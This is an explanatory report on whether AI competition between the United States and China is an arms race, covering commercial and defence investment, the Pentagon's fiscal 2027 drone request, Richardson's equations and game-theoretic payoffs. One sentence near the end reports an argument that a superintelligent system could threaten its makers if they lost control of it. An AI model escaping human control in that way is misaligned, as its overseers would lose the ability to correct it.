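# Models of an AI arms race and the flow of investment between commercial and defence sectors

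## Who pays for AI, and how money moves between companies and armed forces

Artificial intelligence has civilian and military uses, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, treat leadership in it as a source of national power. Politicians and journalists often describe the resulting competition as an arms race. In the classic theories of arms races, which deal with missiles and warships, a government decides how much to spend, pays for the weapons and watches what its rival does. These theories do not fit AI well, because most of the money comes from companies and their investors, who intend to earn it back from civilian customers. Armed forces buy or adapt some of what the companies make.

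Investing a further billion dollars in a commercial AI company could make the country's military AI weaker or stronger. The company will spend the money on engineers, chips and electricity, which defence projects also need and may then have to pay more for. But it may also use the money to train a better model, which the army can rent. Both effects can occur at once. Which is larger depends partly on scale, since a billion dollars is a small sum in commercial AI but a whole year's budget for some defence offices. It also depends on how money moves between the two sectors.

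### Terms

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it and it keeps improving. Electricity is the usual example. It powers factories, hospitals and barracks, and civilian and military power stations use the same kinds of turbines. AI is a newer general-purpose technology.

"Dual-use" is a narrower label, for technology that both civilians and soldiers can use. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, calls the term "somewhat ill-defined" and places AI products along a spectrum. Cloud services, which rent computing power and storage to companies, are at the civilian end, though military AI systems also run on them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are further along, and armed forces adapt them for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Attack drones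 that use AI to find their targets are at the military end, but similar systems could monitor hard-to-reach oil and gas installations.

Commercial capital is money that investors and companies put into AI for profit in civilian markets, including what companies spend on data centres. Defence capital is government defence spending on AI, plus private investment in firms that sell mainly to armed forces. The category depends on the customer, not the product. When Microsoft builds a data centre for its cloud business, the cost is commercial capital, even if the Pentagon later rents some of the machines. An investment in OpenAI is also commercial capital, but a defence ministry's payment to OpenAI for an analysis tool is defence capital. A venture fund's investment in Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, is defence capital even though the money is private.

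Military AI capacity is what armed forces can do with AI in the field, which is separate from how much is spent on AI and from what the country's best laboratories can do. In Ukraine, according to Bego, AI mostly helps drone pilots lock on to targets and get past Russian jamming of the link between pilot and drone. This software is modest by the standards of a leading laboratory, but it counts as capacity because units use it in combat. A far more powerful model adds no military capacity if no unit has connected it to anything.

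### How large each pool is

Commercial capital is by far the largest source of money for AI. The American "hyperscalers", companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft that run the world's largest cloud data centres, put more than $300 billion into data centres, computing equipment and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego. By comparison, Bego puts the total defence spending of all EU member states that year, including pensions and equipment, at about €381 billion. There is no full-year total for the hyperscalers' 2026 investment yet, since most of them close their accounts at the end of December.

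The $300 billion is a rough measure of investment in AI. It includes spending on some buildings and machines that serve ordinary cloud customers with no interest in AI. It leaves out researchers' salaries, the money that investors put directly into AI laboratories, and all spending by companies outside this small group.

Private investment in defence companies is perhaps a sixth of that. Bego's broadest figure for 2025 is just over $48 billion, and large funding rounds for AI and autonomous-drone companies account for much of the growth. American firms receive most of the Western share, and investment in defence technology in the United States is still about three times that in NATO's European members combined.

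The clearest US government figures are for autonomous systems, which are drones and other machines that can do part of their work without an operator. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for these systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Together, the two requests equal about an eighteenth of what the hyperscalers spent in 2025. They include much that is not AI, such as airframes, motors and jammers, and leave out AI unrelated to drones, such as software for intelligence analysts.

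The Pentagon's ordinary budget request for fiscal 2027 was $1.15 trillion, several times what the hyperscalers spent, but armed forces have many other expenses. The House of Representatives' version of the 2027 defence bill would put $335.3 billion into operations and maintenance and $204.1 billion into personnel, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). A defence department therefore has far less freedom to concentrate its spending on computing than a technology company, which can spend most of its free cash on it.

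The Chinese government does not publish what its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, spend on AI. Bego groups China with the United States as the two countries that take the largest share of the world's defence-technology investment, but gives no Chinese figure. Military spending is also hard to separate from civilian spending. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) explains that, under a policy named Military-Civil Fusion, the Chinese state works to remove the barriers between civilian technology and defence production. If a provincial government helps to pay for a laboratory that serves both an online retailer and the air force, it may be impossible to say which of them the money was for. Single figures for Chinese military AI spending, including the alarming ones, are therefore suspect. So are claims about whether China and the United States are matching each other dollar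 for dollar, which someone would have to show to establish that there is an arms race in the strict sense.

### Why the counts disagree

Even for the West, where data are plentiful, published totals differ by a factor of six. Bego reports that defence startups with venture-capital backing in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the 2024 total, and that private defence investment as a whole exceeded $48 billion in 2025. Two missing months cannot account for a gap of $40 billion, so most of it must come from differences in which companies and countries each count covers, and whether it adds private-equity deals and later, larger rounds to early venture funding.

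Readers can't reliably tell from a figure's label which method an analyst used. Phenomenal World reports that venture-capital deals in defence technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025. This description resembles that of Bego's smaller figure, but the amount is closer to Bego's larger one.

Companies that sell to both military and civilian customers are a likely reason that totals differ. In an invented example, nine drone startups raise $100 million each, and a satellite company that earns a third of its revenue from armed forces raises $5 billion. An analyst who counts only firms that sell mainly to the military gets $0.9 billion. One who counts every firm with military sales gets $5.9 billion, and one who counts a third of the satellite company's money, in line with its revenue, gets about $2.6 billion. This report uses the first method to define defence capital,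 which keeps much of the technology industry out of the total but misses some money that matters to soldiers, such as investment in satellite internet.

Bego's two figures also call for caution because the footnote's only source is a report that the data firm PitchBook published on 5 August 2025. Neither the ten months nor the year had ended by then, so the report cannot have measured either total. The figures may well be right, and Phenomenal World's $50 billion lends some support to the larger one, but they are better read as orders of magnitude.

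Growth rates should be more reliable than levels, because an analyst who uses the same odd definition in both years will still capture the trend. Estimates for the West as a whole roughly agree, at about a doubling in 2025, but those for Europe vary widely. Bego cites estimates of around 80 per cent growth in venture-backed investment in dual-use AI in the EU. Phenomenal World gives around 130 per cent for European venture investment in defence and, later, about 40 per cent for the finance raised by European defence startups. All the estimates show an increase from a low base, but they are too inconsistent to support much more than that.

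Government figures can also mislead, because public money passes through several stages and reporters may count it at any of them. The Pentagon requests money. Congress authorises a programme and separately appropriates funds for it. Officials then obligate the funds by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work gets done. The request is the largest and least certain of these numbers. Contract totals also depend on what they include. Bego cites an estimate of $53 billion for the Pentagon's contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, whereas Phenomenal World puts all federal AI contracts at $355 million in 2022 and $4.6 billion in 2023. These figures are compatible because technology companies can sell the Pentagon many products and services that aren't classed as AI.

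Adding public and private money also counts some of it twice. If investors give a drone maker $100 million for a factory and the Pentagon then buys $100 million worth of drones from it, the total for defence capital rises by $200 million, even though the price of the drones already includes part of the cost of the factory.

### The autonomy request for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon proposed to change these proportions abruptly. Its fiscal 2027 request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), up from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. DAWG is a small office that tests drones and the software for controlling many of them together. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this was apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. DAWG had absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era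 effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones that fell short of its promise.

The request was about 242 times the previous year's sum. That ratio exaggerates the change in policy, because much of the Pentagon's spending on autonomy had previously been in other parts of the budget. Jules Hurst, the department's acting comptroller, told reporters that the armed services would carry out many of the programmes themselves, so DAWG would partly serve as an account for passing money to the Army, Navy and Air Force. A fairer comparison is between the $13.4 billion that the department sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 and the $53.6 billion that Hurst announced for autonomy, drone platforms and supply under attack. On that basis the request roughly quadrupled, which is still an extraordinary increase for any budget line, although the categories do not match exactly.

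Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that only $1 billion of the plan's $54.6 billion was in the ordinary annual budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, was to come from a "reconciliation" bill, as part of a $350 billion package for defence, and Congress might not use that procedure. Reconciliation is a special route for budget legislation that needs only a simple majority in both chambers, whereas an ordinary spending bill in practice needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Congress had never used it to fund defence until 2025, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*.

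Hurst gave three reasons for the choice: the department would have more freedom over when to commit the money, the increase was a one-time boost, and the technology was changing too fast for the usual cycle. The Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected this reasoning. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in research and factories when they expect steady orders, and that a single infusion does not create that expectation. It adds that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the first defence reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it in July 2025. If that is a fair guide, the $53.6 billion would have taken years to turn into drones even if Congress had agreed at once.

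Congress did not agree at once. In the spring, Republican leaders planned to use their next reconciliation bill for immigration enforcement and a White House ballroom, leaving defence to a possible later bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026). On 9 June Senator Mitch McConnell, who oversees defence spending in the Senate, said it was "safe to conclude there will not be another reconciliation bill", and Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, agreed, Breaking Defense reported. By August legislators were discussing a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mostly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

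The bill's prospects had not improved by the autumn. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that start-up money for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command depended on the same doubtful bill. According to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said on 19 November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Rogers left open the possibility of a smaller bill to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had created in the defence budget.

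The regular spending bills made up only a small part of the loss. House appropriators kept DAWG at the $1 billion in the base request, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) records a vote of 34 to 27 for their bill on 24 June. Senate appropriators moved into their regular bill nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money. According to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, that bill includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the services. If the $3 billion comes on top of the base request, DAWG would get $4 billion, about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for but nearly eighteen times what the group had the year before.

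| Stage | Date | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|---|
| Received for fiscal 2026 | Previous budget | $225.9 million |
| Requested in the annual budget | April 2026 | $1 billion |
| Requested through reconciliation | April 2026 | $53.6 billion |
| House appropriators' bill | June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate appropriators' bill | November 2026 | Additional $3 billion |
| Enacted for the full fiscal year | As of 8 December 2026 | None |

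Neither bill had become law by early December. The government was running on a stopgap funding measure that expired on 11 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) listed two full-year funding bills in the same package, one for the legislative branch and one for military construction and veterans, but the main defence bill was not included. Agencies on a stopgap generally spend at the previous year's rate, which for DAWG was a small fraction of even the House figure. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence authorisation act, but that act does not itself provide funding.

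The Pentagon would not necessarily give up on drones if its $54.6 billion request failed. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that it could sacrifice some expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Michael conceded that the Pentagon would still buy fewer drones and move more slowly. Congress would also have to approve large shifts of this kind, and its members often have factories for the expensive systems in their districts. Other autonomous weapons have their own budget lines. The House bill, for example, includes $977 million to procure the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters. When comparing defence capital with commercial capital, it is safest to treat the $54.6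 billion as what the Pentagon wanted in April 2026, and the single-digit billions in the two bills as the estimate of what DAWG may get.

### The channels

Procurement is the most direct way for public money to reach a commercial AI company. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded several leading AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each for software agents that can carry out multi-step tasks in national security work. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its three million staff access to commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Even the full $200 million is far less than a hyperscaler spends on data centres in a week, so a contract of that size gives the armed forces access to a product but is unlikely to change what the company builds.

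Governments use research grants to fund work before there is anything to buy. The European Defence Fund, through which the EU supports joint military research, has committed €800 million to projects in AI, digital technology and cyber defence, according to Phenomenal World. Grants suit work that no civilian customer would finance, so they may lead researchers to work on problems with little commercial future.

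Government loans differ from other funding because the company has to repay them. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to manufacturers of critical technologies, which may struggle to get bank loans for a factory with uncertain orders. The office had $1.5 billion for this in fiscal 2026 and asked for nearly $20.2 billion in 2027. All but $216 million of that was in the reconciliation request, so most of the planned expansion faced the same problem as DAWG's. House appropriators offered just over $2.9 billion for the office and two other industrial programmes combined.

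A government that wants a share in a company's success can take an equity stake, often through a state-backed venture fund. Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund buys into firms working on dual-use AI and quantum technology, alongside private venture firms such as AlbionVC and Atlantic Bridge. It is due to receive a further £330 million between 2025 and 2029. Public participation is meant to reassure private investors who would otherwise stay away, but a private partner may also let the state carry the risk on a deal it would have done anyway. The European Investment Bank has helped to set up a similar €1 billion "fund of funds", which invests in other funds whose managers choose the defence startups.

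Private investors also move money between the sectors. Many European funds used to exclude arms makers alongside tobacco companies, but that taboo has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bego counts at least five new specialist defence-technology venture funds in Europe in 2025, bringing the total to 13. The large American asset manager BlackRock launched an exchange-traded fund for European defence shares in June 2025. BlackRock holds roughly 6 to 7 per cent of the arms maker Rheinmetall and of Airbus, which sells both airliners and military aircraft. It is also a major shareholder in the American weapons companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. According to Phenomenal World, BlackRock and its competitor Vanguard are also the largest investors in Chinese military firms that the US government has blacklisted, with about $1.9 billion each.

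Such holdings are weaker evidence of funding than they seem. When an index fund buys existing Rheinmetall shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller, not to Rheinmetall. The company benefits indirectly if demand raises its share price and it can later issue new shares or borrow on better terms. By contrast, a venture fund that buys newly issued shares in a drone startup gives the startup money it can immediately spend on engineers.

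## When a competition counts as an arms race

Scholars of international relations usually define an arms race as a rapid military build-up by rivals, each responding to the other. Politicians use the term more loosely, for almost any hurried contest between countries. The political scientist Michael Wallace quantified the scholarly definition in 1979, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies his version to AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

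Wallace's definition has four conditions. The competitors must be rival states of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. The build-up must be military, so Wallace counts military spending. Both sides must build up unusually fast at the same time. Wallace took 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal growth in defence spending, and placed arms races above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Finally, each side must be spending more because of the other, "and not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". A government that orders frigates to save a shipyard does not meet this last condition.

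Other scholars use different thresholds or none, though most look for growth well above normal. The standard examples are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up by the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Technology races, security dilemmas and markets

In a technology race, countries compete to develop a technology and spread it through their economies. The military effects can be enormous even if no country is building weapons any faster. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, which did not. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

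A security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978, arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The idea is broader than an arms race, since a single new radar station can alarm a neighbour without either state's budget growing by 10 per cent. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, points out that making a rival less secure may benefit a state by deterring an attack. But the rival may respond, sometimes by entering an arms race, and this can cancel the gain or leave both states worse off.

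In an ordinary market, companies compete for customers. They may watch and respond to each other as closely as the British and German navies did, but the result is a change in their revenue and market share.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was an English mathematician and a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and pioneered weather forecasting by calculation. He described the reaction between two armed rivals with a pair of equations:

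dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, which can be approximated by yearly military spending, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival, which makes it add arms faster the more arms the rival has. The term −ax represents how the cost of the country's existing arms slows its buildup. The constant g stands for grievance or ambition, which would make the country arm even if its rival had no arms. The second equation has the same terms for the other country, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

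The two countries are in balance when neither x nor y is changing. Setting both rates to zero gives x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b, and substituting the second into the first gives the level at which the first country would settle:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

Whether they ever reach that level depends on what happens after a small disturbance. Suppose the first country adds $1 billion. The level at which its rival would settle rises by l/b billion, and this in turn raises the first country's own settling level by (k/a) × (l/b), or kl/ab. If that is less than one, each round of reaction is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies away. If it is more than one, each round is larger. The balance is therefore stable when ab exceeds kl, which means that the combined drag outweighs the combined reaction. (In matrix terms, the trace is negative whenever a and b are positive, so stability depends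 on the determinant, ab − kl.)

For a stable case, let both countries start at $20 billion a year, with a = b = 0.4, k = l = 0.2 and g = h = 10. Then ab is 0.16 and kl is 0.04. In the first year each adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 + 10, or $6 billion. The increases shrink every year, and both countries approach (4 + 2)/0.12, or $50 billion. For a runaway case, raise the reactions k and l to 0.5 and leave everything else alone. Now kl is 0.25, which is more than ab, and the formula gives a settling level of minus $100 billion, which no country can reach. Taking the equations in steps of one year gives these paths for each country:

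| Year | Stable case ($ billion) | Runaway case ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 5 | 40.2 | 93.3 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 211.2 |

Spending in the stable case grows by 30 per cent in the first year and stays above Wallace's 10 per cent threshold for three years, even though it eventually levels off. A few years of fast growth can therefore show that a build-up is abnormal, but not that it will grow without limit. Unlimited growth also requires each country to react to the other, because if either k or l is zero, kl is zero and the build-up always settles.

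Instability can also lead to disarmament. If g and h are −10, which represents goodwill instead of grievance, the strongly reacting pair will disarm together if both start at the same level below $100 billion.

### What x would measure for AI

Richardson's equations need a quantity that both sides can observe. Battleships and missiles are easy to count. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists possible equivalents for AI, including research spending, deployed military systems and adoption by businesses. Lewis finds that these measures give mixed results, though they point to an American lead.

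Government defence spending on AI is the closest match to what Richardson had in mind, but it is hard to isolate. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in fiscal 2020. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the Pentagon's AI request for 2021 at roughly $800 million. The department is unlikely to have cut its AI work by five-sixths in a year, so the two figures probably count different things. China publishes no figure. If American officials can't see y, China's spending, they will react to what they believe it to be, as they did in the 1950s when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

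Adding commercial capital makes x much larger, but a different equation then governs most of it. In a simple version, commercial investment C changes according to dC/dt = m(r − c), where r is the return that investors expect, c is what the money costs them and m is how quickly they act. This equation has no term for the rival country's weapons. Those weapons could affect r if they led the company's own government to place large orders, but Pentagon contracts are still small beside the spending of the companies that receive them. The drag term may also change sign, because a profitable data centre helps to pay for the next one, whereas a warship costs money every year that it exists. Commercial capital can therefore grow as fast as weapons spending in an arms race, even if no country has an army. Scharre similarly argues that including private money would raise the total but weaken the case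 for calling it an arms race, since most of that money does not go into weapons.

Each army would most like to know its rival's military AI capacity, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre observed that governments can compare numbers of aircraft and tanks but have no obvious way, short of fighting, to learn whose software for controlling drone swarms is better.

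The quantity that rivals try to increase could also be speed. Biologists speak of an arms race when predators and prey keep adapting to each other. Scharre accepts the term in this looser sense for armies that automate more and more decisions because their opponents' machines react faster. Such a race might cost very little, and it would not show up in budget figures.

### The dispute over the label

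Scharre's 2021 essay makes two objections to the term "AI arms race". One is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and so is closer to electricity than to a tank. Scharre quotes Heather Roff, a scholar of military technology, who wrote in 2019 that the label "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". This is a good argument against applying the label to AI as a whole, but a weaker one against applying it to autonomous drones, which are weapons.

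Scharre also objects that the sums are too small, since the $5 billion was about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. In the 2025 interview Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle suggests that the "arms race" label persists because observers project a battle between companies onto their countries. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and they are fighting over market share in something close to a zero-sum game. Coyle thinks the label does most harm to other countries, because it makes AI policy in a country such as Britain look like a choice between two camps, when the country needs to work out which foreign chips, models and data it can't do without. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the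 Austrian Institute for International Affairs, agrees about other countries but considers the race between the United States and China real. Späth describes those two as competing for the best models, the most computing power and the most talent, so in the terms used here it is mainly a technology race, though one with military stakes.

Arms races in the scholarly sense have no finish line, and Richardson's equations don't contain one. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) objects that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. This counts against comparing AI competition to the race to the Moon, but not against calling it an arms race.

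The case for calling AI competition an arms race starts with what American officials say. Arbel and Tokson, who oppose the idea, collect many examples. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, notes that Chinese policymakers also increasingly describe AI as a field of strategic rivalry.

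Such statements are some evidence that each side is reacting to the other, but people also make them when they want something. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 about a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies pull ahead, according to Transformer. Such statements may also help create a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's faster investment looks aggressive to the other, so officials who believe in a race can create one. In Richardson's model, this corresponds to higher values of k and l.

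### The 1 per cent figure and the fiscal 2027 request

The best evidence for the label is the jump in the Pentagon's request for autonomous weapons. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The total, $74.2 billion, is about 5 per cent of the whole request, or five times Scharre's share.

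However, the two percentages measure different things. The $74.2 billion includes supply, training, factories and remotely piloted aircraft, and it leaves out AI unrelated to drones. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a narrower item, $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure that the armed forces would own. That is about 0.3 per cent of the request, and the programme received nothing in the previous two years. AI's share of the request is therefore above 0.3 per cent and quite possibly well below 5 per cent.

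Congress is also unlikely to provide most of the money, since the $4.2 billion and the $53.6 billion both depended on the stalled reconciliation bill. Senate appropriators list $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about 0.6 per cent of their bill. Their summary seems to count mainly additions to the base request, so the real share is probably somewhat higher. Scharre's 1 per cent still looks reasonable as a rough guide to what Congress may fund, but it is less reliable as a guide to what the Pentagon wants.

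Wallace's test is about growth, so a small share of defence spending does not rule out an arms race. The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is about 31 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, and a budget line can grow at that pace for a long time and still be a small part of defence spending.

Scharre could reply that Wallace meant military spending as a whole. On that measure, the 2027 request exceeds Wallace's threshold only if it includes the $350 billion of reconciliation money. The U.S. Government's budget text gives a total increase of $441 billion, or 44 per cent, over 2026. Without the reconciliation money, the increase is $91 billion, or about 9 per cent before inflation, which is just under the threshold. The total in the Senate appropriators' bill almost exactly matches the ordinary request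 that it covers. The next Congress may approve less. After the midterm elections, McDougall (2026) reported in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a cap of $1 trillion, roughly the 2026 level.

Even the full 44 per cent would have been weak evidence of an AI arms race in particular. Only about an eighth of the $441 billion was for drones and counter-drone systems, measured as the increase over the $16.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for them in 2026. Much of the rest was for munitions, missile defence, ships and aircraft.

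It seems fairer to judge growth within the relevant class of weapons than across the whole military budget, which includes unrelated spending such as infantry pay. American spending on autonomy passes that test, even at the sums now before Congress. But without Chinese figures, no one can show that both budgets are rising abnormally fast, and the American documents give several reasons for the American increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and also cites shortages that US operations exposed in 2026. The Department of War's overview promises hundreds of thousands of jobs, a domestic motive of the kind Wallace excluded. An arms race in autonomous weapons between the United States and China is therefore plausible but unproven.

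Calling a competition an arms race has practical consequences, because armies that believe they are in a race may skip tests. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. No rival was racing to build one, but under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000.

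### Three hard cases

Suppose that one cloud company builds data centres because another has just announced bigger ones. This is market competition, because the rivals are companies and their purpose is commercial. That holds even though the build-up is fast and each side is reacting to the other, so that Richardson's equations might fit the numbers. It also holds if one company is American and the other Chinese. But if the Chinese army concludes that the American data centres will one day run American weapons, a security dilemma can begin without either company intending it.

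Subsidising chip factories because a rival state does is harder to classify. The competitors are states reacting to each other, but the chips may go into phones, cars or missiles. Späth describes governments using industrial policy and export controls in this way to secure the inputs to AI. A state that would still pay even if the chips had no military use is in a technology race. If it is paying mainly to secure chips for missiles, the subsidy belongs in x, even if the money comes from the commerce ministry and does not appear in any defence budget.

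In the third case, two rival armies both buy drones after watching another country's war. This is close to what American officials say happened. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the Pentagon's request, told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. The Associated Press's *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) linked the request to weapons used in the Iran war. The armies are rivals, the purpose is military and the build-up is fast, but both armies are responding to the same lesson rather than to each other. In Richardson's equations, g and h have risen, while k and l may be zero.

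Spending figures alone aren't enough to distinguish this case from an arms race. Two armies that ignore each other completely, with k = l = 0, a = b = 0.2 and g = h = 10, would each go from spending $20 billion to $26 billion the next year, then $30.8 billion, and on towards $50 billion. This is exactly the path in the stable case above, where the rivals do react. The difference appears only if one country stops raising its spending. If it stays at $20 billion, a rival that reacts to it will settle at $35 billion, whereas one that ignores it will still go to $50 billion. Congress may be about to provide a rough test by funding only a small part of the Pentagon's drone request, but outsiders would need to see Chinese drone budgets to learn the result.

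## What the competitors are assumed to want

Richardson's equations describe how strongly a country reacts to its rival, but not what the country is trying to achieve. Most of the recent models of AI competition use game theory. They assign each side payoffs, which are numbers for how much it values each possible outcome, and derive its choices from them. The choice of payoffs determines much of the conclusion.

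Four goals are common in these models. A government that wants absolute wealth cares only about its own country's prosperity, whereas one that wants relative power also cares how strong its rival is. In some models, each side wants above all to be the first to gain a capability that decides the contest. Companies want profit, and care about national power only as far as it affects their revenue and costs.

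Suppose that opening a country's AI market would add $30 billion a year to its own output and $50 billion to its rival's, while closing it would add $10 billion to its own output and nothing to its rival's. A government that wants wealth would open the market, but one that cares only about the gap between the two countries' output would close it, because the rival would gain $20 billion a year more from an open market. A government determined to be first would favour whichever policy gave its laboratories more computing power, and a company would favour whichever brought it more customers.

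### Relative power and the prisoner's dilemma

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express relative goals in one line. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The security of country i, facing country j, is

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

where m is a country's AI capability and ψ (psi) is how much country i minds its rival's. If ψ is zero, the goal is absolute. If ψ is one, only the gap counts. The three economists argue that whenever ψ is above zero and safety work slows progress, both countries will cut safety to the lowest workable level. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

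The formula alone does not give that result. Suppose each country reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 6 if it holds back. Racing then adds 4 to a country's payoff at every value of ψ, because ψ applies only to the rival's capability, which the country's own choice does not affect. At ψ = 0.5, each country gets 5 if both race and 3 if both hold back, so both race and are better off for it. Mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint only when ψ is above one.

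For ψ to change what a country does, racing must have a cost and must also set the rival back. In an invented game with both features, each country has a capability of 10 if neither races. A country that races gains 2 and takes 2 from its rival by outbidding it for chips and engineers, but its hurried work leads to accidents that cost it 3. One country's payoffs are then:

| Choices | Payoff | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1 |
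|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 10 − 10ψ | 10 | 0 |
| Only this country races | 9 − 8ψ | 9 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 8 − 12ψ | 8 | −4 |
| Both race | 7 − 10ψ | 7 | −3 |

At ψ = 0, racing lowers a country's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, so both hold back. At ψ = 1, racing raises it by 1 whatever the rival does, so both race and end up with −3 instead of 0. The better choice switches from holding back to racing at ψ = 0.5. The technology is the same in both columns, and only the governments' attitude to each other differs.

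Nobody has measured ψ for any government, and it could differ between the US and China. The formula also handles shared disasters badly. If two equal countries with ψ = 1 each lost half their capability in an AI accident, their payoffs would stay at zero.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute the payoff for racing alone. They accept, for the sake of argument, two premises held by those who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on these premises, even the winner is in great danger. A rival that learned of the project might bomb the data centres before it was finished.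 A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people in command of the system could overthrow their own country's constitution.

Under this argument, only the payoff for racing alone changes in the ψ = 1 column above, falling from 1 to, say, −1. If the rival restrains itself, restraint now gives 0 and racing gives −1. If the rival races, racing still gives −3 and restraint −4. Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both restrain themselves, and in the other, both race.

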